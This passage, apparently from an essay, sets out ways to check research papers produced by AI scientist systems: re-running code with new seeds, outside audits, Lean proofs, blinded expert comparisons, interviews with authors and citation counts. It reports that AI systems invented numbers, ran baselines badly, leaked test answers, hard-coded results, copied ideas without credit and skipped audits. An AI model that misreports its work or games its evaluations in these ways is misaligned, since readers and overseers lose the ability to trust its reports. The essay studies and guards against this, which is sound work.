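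Google's developers audited their own system, ScientistOne, alongside four competitors, and they had built it to pass checks of this kind. They say that the figures for The AI Scientist-v2 on rule-breaking and on method and code are not comparable with the others because the tasks did not suit that system. People confirmed every problem that the software flagged in the first three columns, which removes false alarms but doesn't find problems that the software missed. It missed at least one, in a DeepScientist paper that used the same column trick, where only two of five automated judges objected. ScientistTwo's developers also report four integrity audits of their own system, which call for the same caution.

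### Seeds and baselines

A random seed sets a program's random choices, such as a neural network's initial weights. Changing the seed changes the result a little, so you can't tell an improvement from luck with a single run. Suppose a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a new method is no better than the old one. With one run of each, the new method will still appear at least 1 point better about 24% of the time. If you average five runs of each, that falls to about 6%.

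Keeping the best of many variants inflates its score. If 20 variants are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points above their true level on average. Re-running the winning variant with the same seed will reproduce the inflated score exactly, while new seeds will bring it back down.

In one AI-generated repository, the reported score on an image task rose from 99.31 to 99.42 over twelve rounds of optimisation, and auditors who ran the official pipeline also got 99.42. If the score varies with a standard deviation of only 0.07, the best of twelve versions that were all as good as the original would score about 0.11 higher by chance. The reproduction therefore confirms the final score but doesn't show whether the optimisation improved anything.

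Re-running the results also means checking the baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat. A system can make its method look good by giving the baseline poor settings or by not running it properly. In the e-fold experiment, Sakana's first system was supposed to try four settings but used only one. It also failed to re-run the standard method, then reported that the energy-saving method gave better results. Beel and colleagues call that result impossible because the energy-saving method is a shortened version of the standard one and can at best match it, but a reader who didn't know this would see a positive result with a chart.

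Their evaluation was small but independent. They gave the system a topic, a working experiment on film ratings and two seed ideas, and it added ten ideas of its own. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, and one had the placeholder "Conclusions Here" instead of conclusions. The system's own reviewer rejected all seven, mostly for using a single small dataset, but missed all the serious errors. The system ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current software.

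### Rebuilding from the paper, and new data

Someone who writes new code from the paper alone will get a different result if the original depended on an unmentioned trick or a bug. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave the task of writing this new code to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent made twelve attempts on four papers and matched all 158 results it set out to replicate. However, it divided the papers into results differently from one attempt to the next, so the 158 results are not a fixed set of tests.

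A larger test came out much worse. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and defined success in advance. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the authors had released code, data and trained models. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents mostly gave up early. These rates measure the agents more than the papers, so an agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against that result.

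The last check is to test the method on new data, which is the best protection against a system that has tuned its method to the test set. Software that repeatedly changes a method and checks the test score can do this even if its code has no errors. A result on one small dataset, like the film ratings in Beel and colleagues' evaluation, should count as evidence only about that dataset until someone tests the method on another.

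### An audit by outsiders

The best independent audit of 2026 is *Beyond the Text*, by Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Science and Technology of China. They started with all 188 repositories released by the developers of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on the best published AI models. Each repository should contain a report, the code and the results. The researchers excluded 92, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was missing. For the other 96, three Claude models flagged possible problems, three of the researchers checked each flag by hand, and agents re-ran the experiments.

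- In 28 repositories (29%), the code contradicted the report or had a similar fault.
- Only 33 (34%) reproduced their reported numbers.
- Only 25 (26%) reproduced their numbers and had no such fault in the code.

The most common fault, found in ten repositories, was code that differed substantially from the described method. Seven leaked information about the test answers into training or tuning. Four left out part of the method, and four used settings other than those reported. One had its results typed into the code. None replaced the dataset it claimed to use with an artificial one without disclosing it, a fault Undark reported in The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory.

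In eight repositories, re-running the code reproduced the reported numbers even though the code didn't support the report, so a check that only re-runs code would have passed all eight. In one of them, the report credited a gain on a standard benchmark to a new input feature, but the evaluation code used a different technique.

Shen and colleagues counted a blocked run as a failure, so the 63 repositories that didn't reproduce their numbers can't all be counted as false reports. In one case, a file that should have held a trained model was a web page saved under the wrong name. The auditors could run only the last stage, which gave 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. The sample also leaves out half of the output and comes from one system, so its failure rate could be higher or lower than that of a representative sample.

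An audit can also help the people who run such a system. *Agon* (2026) describes a project in which the AI component in charge had written "no audit needed" in its notes. By the time the developers added an auditing agent, the system had spent $579, and nobody had investigated 19 sets of experiments with a success rate of zero. Every later audit in the project found problems.

### How human papers do

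These rates are hard to interpret without a comparison, and the closest one comes from a public challenge run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from papers accepted at ICML 2026. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the results cover 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. Participants verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, reproduced 266 papers (12%) in full, and falsified or contested at least one claim in 23%.

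Each paper had about 16 claims, so if false claims were scattered evenly, the 23% would correspond to fewer than 2% of claims. Some of the falsifications were also wrong. Dong and colleagues mention one that the organisers withdrew because the participant had compared running times in different units. The participants chose which papers to test, an automated judge graded their logbooks, and different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. A participant on Hugging Face's forum explained that a verdict applies to the logbook, not the paper. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered early participants $20 of computing credit, so many tests had to be small.

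Still, the challenge found real errors in papers that had passed main-track review. They included a flawed theorem, a training objective that differed between the paper and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler added to make texts equally long. Several authors confirmed the errors and began correcting them.

Dong and colleagues have a cleaner sample because they audited all 36 accepted papers at a small conference, STAI-X 2026. An AI agent tried to reproduce 133 figures and tables, spending at most 30 minutes on each, and only 48 attempts produced output. People approved every complaint before the papers' authors saw it. The audit raised 20 problems in 10 of the 36 papers (28%), such as missing code and differences between the code and the paper. The conference required authors to settle every problem before publication, and they eventually settled all 20.

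That 28% is close to AutoSOTA's 29%, which suggests that mismatches between paper and code are common in machine learning research and not specific to AI systems. But the two audits counted different things, so I would not rely much on the similarity. The STAI-X agent let authors explain gaps in advance and flagged only faults they could fix. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit without the authors' explanations, the share of results flagged as needing action rose from 58% to 72%. AI-generated papers usually come without anyone to explain them, so an audit would flag more of them even if their code were equally good.

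The STAI-X authors answered the complaints and repaired their code, while nobody checked the AutoSOTA repositories until outsiders did. When a company announces that a paper has been accepted, its staff can do the authors' work, as Sakana's staff did when they read the code before submitting.

Some venues have begun to check results as part of review. Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers by AI systems, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes one of the accepted papers, which had to pass correctness checks and a code audit. An acceptance there is stronger evidence of soundness than one from a workshop whose reviewers read only the text.

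### Formal proof

Mathematics allows a stronger check than any of these. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a theorem and every step of its proof, and a program verifies the steps. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated axioms, regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive the accompanying paper is. Picking the one proof that passes out of 1,000 attempts doesn't make it less valid.

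People still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, because if a definition contains a mistake, Lean may correctly verify a theorem that applies to nothing. They also need to look for unusual axioms and for the word "sorry", which Lean's users write in place of a missing proof step.

Lean proofs can reduce the work of checking a result, as OpenAI's August 2026 release shows. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that its system produced the arguments, while its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and take responsibility for their correctness. A file in the release lists twelve main results, with the location of each formal statement and the axioms it uses. A sceptic can therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. The same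 file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human peer review had not yet begun.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 and which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who confirmed it and wrote a 19-page companion paper. They included Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Bloom had been the main critic of OpenAI in October 2025, when the company claimed to have solved problems that the literature had already settled. It also reports a view among the mathematicians involved that *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's most selective journal, would have accepted the May proof immediately if a human had written it.

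On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, without prior peer review. Mathematicians have had almost no time to confirm or reject them. They need to check the statements in the manuscripts with Lean proofs, but they need to read the others in full, which takes much longer. At one working day per manuscript, which is optimistic for research mathematics, one person would need nearly three years to read all 722.

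Experience with informal proofs is a reason to wait for those readings. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who works on First Proof, a project that tests AI on mathematical problems. He said the team learned from the first round "how difficult it can be to check the correctness of the results", because the models make mistakes that no human who understood the terms would make. For the second round, the team planned to pay mathematicians to review the answers anonymously.

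A new theorem with a sound Lean proof is much better evidence than an accepted workshop paper that a system can do research, because the theorem's correctness doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. But it is evidence only about mathematics, since nobody can write a Lean proof that a drug works or that a training method will help on next year's models.

### What it takes to audit ten papers

Suppose a company announces ten AI-generated papers and releases the code. Dong and colleagues' repeat audits of ten papers took a median of 40 minutes and an average of 25 million tokens (the units of text that language models read and write) per paper. I assume an average price of $1 per million tokens, half an hour to read each clean report, and two hours to investigate each paper the software flags.

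| Task | Machine cost | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up about 150 references | Close to nothing | 1 hour |
| Software compares the method with the code and runs what it can | 250 million tokens, or $250, over about 7 hours | 3 hours |
| A person investigates about four flagged papers | None | 8 hours |
| Total | About $250 | 12 hours |

Three reviewers per paper would spend 60 to 120 hours on the same ten papers, at two to four hours a review.

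The number of faults to expect depends on the error rate and on the software's accuracy. Shen and colleagues' tool found 23 of the 28 faulty repositories, and, working back from their percentages, it wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. Counting one false claim per faulty paper, ten papers would give these averages:

| Share of papers with a false claim | False claims present | Found | False alarms |
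| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 29% (the AutoSOTA rate) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

At the AutoSOTA rate, the audit has a 94% chance of finding at least one false claim. A paper that the software flags has a 59% chance of being faulty, and one that it clears has a 9% chance. When faults are rarer, most flags are false alarms, so a flag alone does not justify publishing an accusation.

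The choice of software matters even more. On the same repositories, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent Codex flagged 19 of the 28 faulty ones (68%) and 47 of the 68 sound ones (69%), so its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave no information about which repositories were faulty. A method adapted from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) flagged 94 of the 96, though it was designed to find somewhat different faults. Shen and colleagues built both the best-performing tool and the test, so the tool will probably do a little worse on new papers.

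Twelve hours isn't enough for a complete audit. If the ten papers have 39 figures and tables, as Dong and colleagues' ten did, only about 14 would produce output within the time limit. Repeating every project five times would cost up to $7,000 at the $140 that Clune estimated for a paper by The AI Scientist, and up to $188,000 at ScientistTwo's average of $3,765. An auditor on a budget would do the cheap checks on all ten papers and the expensive checks on two or three, chosen at random so that the company can't influence the choice.

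### Correct, but known or trivial

A result can be correct without being new. mvidmar notes in *The AI Architect* that Lean verified each logical step of the August proofs but could not check whether someone had already written the same argument. The problems that OpenAI claimed to have solved in October 2025 had correct solutions, but other people had already published them.

AI scientist systems are prone to mistaking known ideas for new ones because they judge novelty by searching for keywords. Sakana's first system labelled all twelve ideas in Beel and colleagues' test as novel. One was micro-batching, a well-known way to train a model on small portions of data. Another was adaptive learning rates, which the researchers had supplied and knew to be old. A specialist would catch both in minutes, so it makes sense to ask one before re-running the experiments with new seeds and new data.

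Whether a result is trivial is harder to judge, because experts disagree about what matters, but some cases are clear. In one of the seven manuscripts, the system called an algorithm energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although it also used more memory. Even if re-running the code with enough seeds confirmed the difference, the saving would be about 1%.

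## Comparing AI and human papers with blinded experts

Re-running a paper's code can show that its results are real, but neither that nor acceptance shows that the work is as good as what a researcher would have done with the same question. If a workshop accepts a system's paper on coloured digits, the reviewers have compared it with the other submissions, not with what a graduate student would have written given the same question, three weeks and computing power.

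In a blinded comparison, experts judge AI and human papers without knowing which is which. The result is a rate, such as experts preferring the AI system's paper in 40% of pairs. Unlike an acceptance rate, it doesn't depend on who else submitted. Whoever runs the comparison also sees all of the system's outputs, so its failures are counted even if the developer would not have reported them.

### What a fair comparison needs

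The human and AI papers should cover the same topics. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) worried that a language model might choose safer topics than people do, and that reviewers would then be scoring the choice of topic. They fixed seven topics, let each researcher pick one, and had the model write an idea on the same topic. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes a stricter match, which ties each human idea and its model counterpart to the same set of earlier papers.

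Equal budgets are harder to arrange because people and software use different resources. One workable rule is to set the same deadline and computing limit for both, and to report how much money each spent. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts, allows each run 40 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) and 120 hours of elapsed time. A separate agent does all the coding, so the score depends mainly on which experiments the system chose.

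The number of attempts matters as much as the number of hours. A system can win by entering the best of 150 attempts against a person's only attempt, even if its typical attempt is worse. Either both sides should submit once, or both should see their scores and try again.

The judges should then read everything the system wrote, or a random sample of it. If the developer picks the papers, the comparison also measures how well the developer chooses. The human papers need the same care, because if some researchers give up partway, those who finish may be better than average.

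Formatting should not reveal whether a person or an AI wrote a paper. For *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five papers by an AI system and 15 by people, all on detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal images. The team first stripped the templates, fonts and layouts from the human papers. But it had favoured highly cited papers when selecting them, and specialists with more than five years in the field may well have recognised some.

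It also helps to have each judge read two papers on the same question and say which is better, because a harsh judge is then equally harsh to both. *PaperOrchestra* (2026) used this method to test software that writes papers, but did not test whether the software can do the research. Eleven researchers made 180 paired judgements on 40 papers. The system's literature reviews beat or tied with the human ones 43% of the time, so the share of outright wins was probably lower.

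A preference alone can hide the fact that both papers are bad, so judges should also answer three questions about each one:

- Are its main claims correct?
- Are they new?
- Would you build on this work in your own research?

Conference forms ask about the first two. The last one is harder to answer generously, because the judge has to imagine spending months of their own time on the answer. The order of the questions also matters. The scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* rated a criticism's significance only if they had found it correct, so interesting mistakes earned no credit. Judges could apply the same rule to papers.

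### How many judgements a comparison needs

Suppose that experts prefer the AI paper in 40% of pairs in the long run. A small study could easily get 50% by luck and report a tie. The usual formula for the number of judgements, where p is the true preference rate, is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (0.5 − p)]²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For p = 0.4, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 gives 13.9, which squared is about 190.

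| True preference for the AI paper | Independent judgements needed |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 19 |
| 30% | 47 |
| 40% | 190 |
| 45% | 780 |

A very weak system is therefore cheap to expose, while showing that a system is nearly as good as researchers takes hundreds of judgements.

The judgements also have to be independent, but five judgements of the same pair overlap, and the overlap grows as experts agree more often. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 paid participants with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written research reports, and two people who had read the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. At that level of agreement, and with opinion evenly divided overall, a study with five judges per pair would need about 320 judgements on 64 pairs to match 190 independent ones.

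That design still takes less work, because writing a paper takes longer than reading one. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each assigned idea. If judges take two to four hours to read a paper, 64 pairs with five judges each would take about 8,000 to 9,000 hours of human work, compared with about 21,000 for 190 pairs with one judge each.

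Disagreement among judges also makes the weaker side look better than it is. If each judge picks the better paper 70% of the time, two judges agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, as the participants did. With such judges, a system whose papers are always worse would still win 30% of its pairs, and a 40% preference rate would mean that the system's paper was better in only 25% of pairs. The participants' 58% agreement was on pairs of AI reports, which may be more alike than an AI paper and a human one, so the distortion could be smaller in practice. A developer who reports a preference rate should also report how often the judges agreed.

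### Two questions from unpublished papers

Existing studies meet only some of these conditions. Kirgis and colleagues matched the question well by taking the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and adjusted through its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that sounds when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a top conference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* calls this design a shadow evaluation.

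The authors gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, with confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5. They were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' early hypotheses similar to their own first ideas. The agents also did nearly all of the engineering without help. But they tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them within about ten hours when early tests failed, and spent the rest of the week on negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

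The agents had access to automated reviewers throughout. The system's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which accepted 72% of ScientistTwo's papers, recommended accepting early drafts of work that experts later rejected outright.

A shadow evaluation is not a blinded comparison. The reviewers knew that software had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which can make a different approach look wrong. No outside experts compared the agent's paper with the human one side by side, and the human authors had far more time than the agent. The researchers who ran the evaluation disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

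These biases probably didn't decide the result, though. Both AI papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which alone would have got them rejected without review. One had no figures in its main text, while the human paper had 15. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same faults. This time the agent found a suitable real-world dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and still made no novel contribution.

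The rejections should count for less in a forecast than they seem to, because failure was already the more likely outcome. Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that the agents' papers would earn at least a weak accept. The design is easy to repeat, and the team plans to test a larger set of papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Using published papers and outside experts would remove the authors' bias, as Kirgis and colleagues note of a parallel study in the natural sciences, but the system might then find the original paper.

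### Twenty-eight researchers against 150 attempts

An Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had the opposite result. Agents had to train small language models out of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever the user believes. A method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

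For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and a leaderboard. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas covering seven behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. The team implemented the human ideas faithfully and scored them on the same benchmarks. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours.

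Chen and his co-authors decline to call this a direct comparison, for two reasons. The agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score, but the researchers could not. The AI figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. If 150 equally good methods have noisy scores, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above the method's true level. With four methods, about the number of human ideas per behaviour, it will be only 1.0 above.

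The scoring rule made the lack of feedback a bigger disadvantage, because overlooking one benchmark was enough for a zero. An agent in the same position would have seen the score and tried again. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without also damaging the model's general abilities.

Whether the comparison was fair depends on what it is used for. Agents cost about $4 an hour and researchers $150, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 excluding GPUs, less than the $1,200 for one eight-hour human idea. That makes the agents an excellent buy for a laboratory deciding how to spend its money. The comparison is much less informative about whether an agent's research judgement matches a person's, because the agents probably needed about 20 attempts to beat the best of four human ones, assuming their attempts came at a steady rate.

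The study also included a more evenly matched comparison, between 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Because the agents could drop the human idea after a fair try, this is evidence that the starting point matters little when many attempts follow. It doesn't show that the agents' own ideas were as good as the human ones.

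The agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results can't be due to the model. One set beat experienced researchers, while the other wrote papers that experts rejected, most likely because the tasks differed. Chen and his co-authors gave their agents a score to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues let the agents decide what would count as an answer. Peer review is mostly meant to test the second kind of work, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on such work.

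### Ideas that scored well until someone tried them

The most carefully blinded comparisons so far concern research ideas, which take much less work to produce than papers. In the 2024 study, 49 researchers in language processing each wrote one idea, and 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews of human and AI ideas. All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small test, expert judges could tell the AI ideas from the human ones only 50% of the time. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel (5.64 out of 10, against 4.84) and slightly less feasible, though the difference in feasibility could have been chance.

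The study compared the best of many ideas from the software with researchers' ordinary work. The software, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, discarded all but about 200 as duplicates, and entered the ones it ranked highest. The researchers spent 5.5 hours on average, and 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot. They ranked their submissions in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

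A year later, the same group had people carry out the ideas. Si and colleagues assigned 43 researchers at random to a human idea or an AI idea, without saying which it was, and 58 blinded reviewers scored the resulting short papers and their code. Scores are out of 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
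| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. The larger drop in their scores is statistically solid, but the final lead of the human ideas is not. That lead looks significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but not if each of the 43 ideas counts once, which is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent. People also spent longer on the human ideas (113 hours against 94), which may have widened the gap. Twenty-three of the 66 people who started did not finish.

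The weak correlation between the two sets of scores is the more useful finding for assessing an AI scientist system. Experts who read a proposal could not predict well how the project would turn out. A reviewer who reads a finished paper without running the code is better placed to judge the work, but by less than one would like.

Newer models haven't clearly closed the gap. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had reviewers rate proposals by AI agents and by people, using 2026 papers as the human reference. In one comparison, the agents' overall rating was about 11 points below the human average of 50. They were only 2 points lower on presentation but 15 points lower on chance of success, the largest gap. Ideas that people had already turned into papers are probably tougher competition than ideas written within ten days, so this result conflicts less with the 2024 one than it seems to.

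### Experts told to look for copying

Blinded reviewers called the AI ideas more novel, but they took 32 minutes on average to write a review, and tracing an idea to its source can take much longer. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to assume that the documents contained copied ideas and to search for the sources.

The experts examined 50 AI-generated documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals written with the 2024 study's software, four were examples the study had published, and ten were papers by Sakana's first AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). When they gave a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors and asked them to confirm the score.

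The original authors confirmed copying in 12 of the 50 documents (24%), seven of which were direct copies. Including cases where the original authors couldn't be reached, the total was 18 (36%). The confirmed cases included two of the four showcase proposals and three of the ten AI Scientist papers. None of the documents credited its sources, and the direct copies had passed the software's own novelty check. The researchers also built a test set of deliberately copied proposals, and a commercial plagiarism checker and several search tools were poor at detecting the copying.

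The study has no human control group, so it can't show how much worse the software was than a typical researcher. A suspicious expert might also find uncredited borrowing in some human proposals, especially at score 4, which covers a mix of two or three earlier methods. The seven direct copies are harder to excuse. The models have also changed a great deal since the study.

Splitting the work between two groups of experts can solve this problem. One group can judge quality without knowing who wrote the papers, while the other searches for the sources of every paper, human and AI, and contacts the earlier authors about each close match.

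### When judges can tell

Blinding fails if readers can tell from the prose whether a human or an AI wrote the paper. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one reader judged 120 introductions to scientific papers, half written by Claude, and identified 108 correctly. But *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, and another in which eight experienced reviewers of shoulder and elbow surgery struggled to tell AI-written research abstracts from human ones. Results probably vary with the model, the length of the text and how much AI writing the judge has read.

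Reviewers can also mistake human work for AI work. In *IdeaTaste*, about 40% of reviews of human proposals labelled them AI-generated, and the share for the agents' proposals was 46 points higher. If recognising an AI proposal made reviewers mark it down on every criterion, presentation scores should have dropped too, but they barely did. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lower ratings reflect the proposals themselves.

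Rewriting every paper in one style, as the 2024 study did, hides the author better, but it also removes differences in clarity, which are part of a paper's quality. In the shadow evaluations, for example, the agents' prose was criticised as impenetrable, and an AI rewrite would have prevented that criticism. It may be better to leave the text alone, ask each judge to guess whether a human or an AI wrote it, and report the preferences separately for right and wrong guesses. If AI papers do worse only among judges who recognised them, prejudice is a likely cause, although those judges may have read more carefully.

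Experts can also agree and be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated safety research could look compelling but contain serious errors that both human and AI reviewers miss. Adding more judges would not help, since they would all make the same mistake. A blinded comparison measures expert opinion, so it doesn't replace re-running the code.

### Asking the authors

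Another test is to question the authors instead of judging the text. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, whose group tested The AI Scientist with noisy data, was serving a two-week turn as an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which judges papers on whether the evidence supports the claims. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, he picked ten submissions that were due for rejection without review and invited the authors to talk about them first.

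One author withdrew, one was too busy, and one booked a call but never appeared. Of the seven papers whose authors he met, only one had authors who could answer every question. For three others, the authors could explain the general idea but not the technical details. The remaining three papers each had a sole author who could not answer basic questions about the problem, the notation or the claimed results. Two of them later sent written answers, which the Pangram detector rated as 100% AI-generated.

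These papers were already heading for rejection, so three out of seven is not an estimate for submissions in general. It's also unclear how much of each paper was written by software. Shah used a language model to help him read the papers, and he was concerned with whether authors could take responsibility for their work. Even the paper whose authors answered every question had a major error in one of its main results, which they then acknowledged.

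Shah and three colleagues have since tried to automate the interview with greCAPTCHA, a test that generates questions from a paper for its author to answer under supervision. Each of 31 researchers answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. Scores on people's own papers were higher than scores on unfamiliar ones in about 90% of comparisons. Multiple-choice questions hardly helped, because people could find the answers in the PDF. At best, the test misjudged about one case in five, which is far too many to justify accusing anyone of misconduct.

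When a company announces an accepted paper, the person to question is whoever signed it. If that person can explain why the experiments were designed as they were and where the method would fail, then somebody has understood the work, and readers don't have to rely on the system's account alone. The system can answer questions too, but a language model will give a plausible reason for any choice, so its answers are useful only if the logs of the original run confirm them. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers and says that the approach is hard to scale to thousands of submissions. For the handful of papers in an announcement, it takes about as much time as one extra review per paper.

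## Counting citations and later use

Reviewers, auditors and blinded judges all assess a paper soon after it is finished, so they can't know whether other researchers will build on it. Citations and other signs of use later show whether they have, and this evidence comes from people who had no part in the assessment.

Raw citation counts are hard to compare because some fields cite more than others and older papers have had longer to collect citations. A field-normalised count corrects for both:

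normalised count = the paper's citations ÷ the average for papers of the same field and age

A paper with a normalised count of 1 has an average number of citations for its comparison group. For an accepted AI-generated paper, the best comparison group is the human-written papers that the same venue accepted in the same cycle, since they had the same audience and started collecting citations at the same time. A workshop paper should be compared with the workshop's other papers, not with main-track papers.

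### What an ordinary paper collects

Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed 1,527 ICML 2023 submissions for 16 months. The average paper received 14.73 citations, but about half received four or fewer, and one received 979. A paper with 11 citations was in or near the top quarter, yet its normalised count (citations divided by the average) would be only 0.75 because a few very popular papers raise the average. For a handful of AI-generated papers, reporting each one's rank within the comparison group is therefore better.

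The sample includes rejected papers, so comparing against accepted papers alone would be a tougher test. Among authors with several accepted papers, the papers they had ranked highest before review averaged 27 citations, and those they had ranked lowest averaged 14.

Su and colleagues also found that citations came in bursts around major conference deadlines, and that the bursts grew with the number of submissions. A fair comparison of two papers therefore requires counting their citations over the same calendar window as well as the same length of time.

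Finding a paper's citations mostly means matching its title to a record in a database. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) matched 77% of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to records in Semantic Scholar. Most of the unmatched submissions were rejected papers never posted as preprints, so the gap matters less for accepted papers. Workshop papers need more care because many later become conference papers, and a new title can split one project's citations between two records.

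### Whether citations measure quality

Citations can be used to check whether reviewers and later readers value the same things. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores of its 414 accepted papers with their citations. The correlation between a paper's score and the logarithm of its citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

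This may be partly because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which leaves little variation in scores to correlate with citations. Results for later years are similar. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, found correlations of 0.12 to 0.19 for accepted ICLR papers and about 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS, leaving out papers with no citations. A correlation of 0.15 means that review scores account for about 2% of the variation in the logarithm of citations.

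Reviewers are better at identifying highly cited papers when the sample includes weaker submissions. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), human reviewers' ten highest-rated submissions, out of 126, included five of the 13 most cited, compared with about one expected by chance. Several language-model review methods each identified between one and four. With only 13 highly cited papers, these differences could easily be due to chance.

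Acceptance is therefore a weak predictor of how much a paper will be used. Citation counts add information that the reviews did not contain, but some of it is unrelated to research quality. In the 2014 data, the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations was its reviewers' confidence (a correlation of 0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing made reviewers more confident and later attracted readers. If so, AI papers may gain some citations from fluent prose alone.

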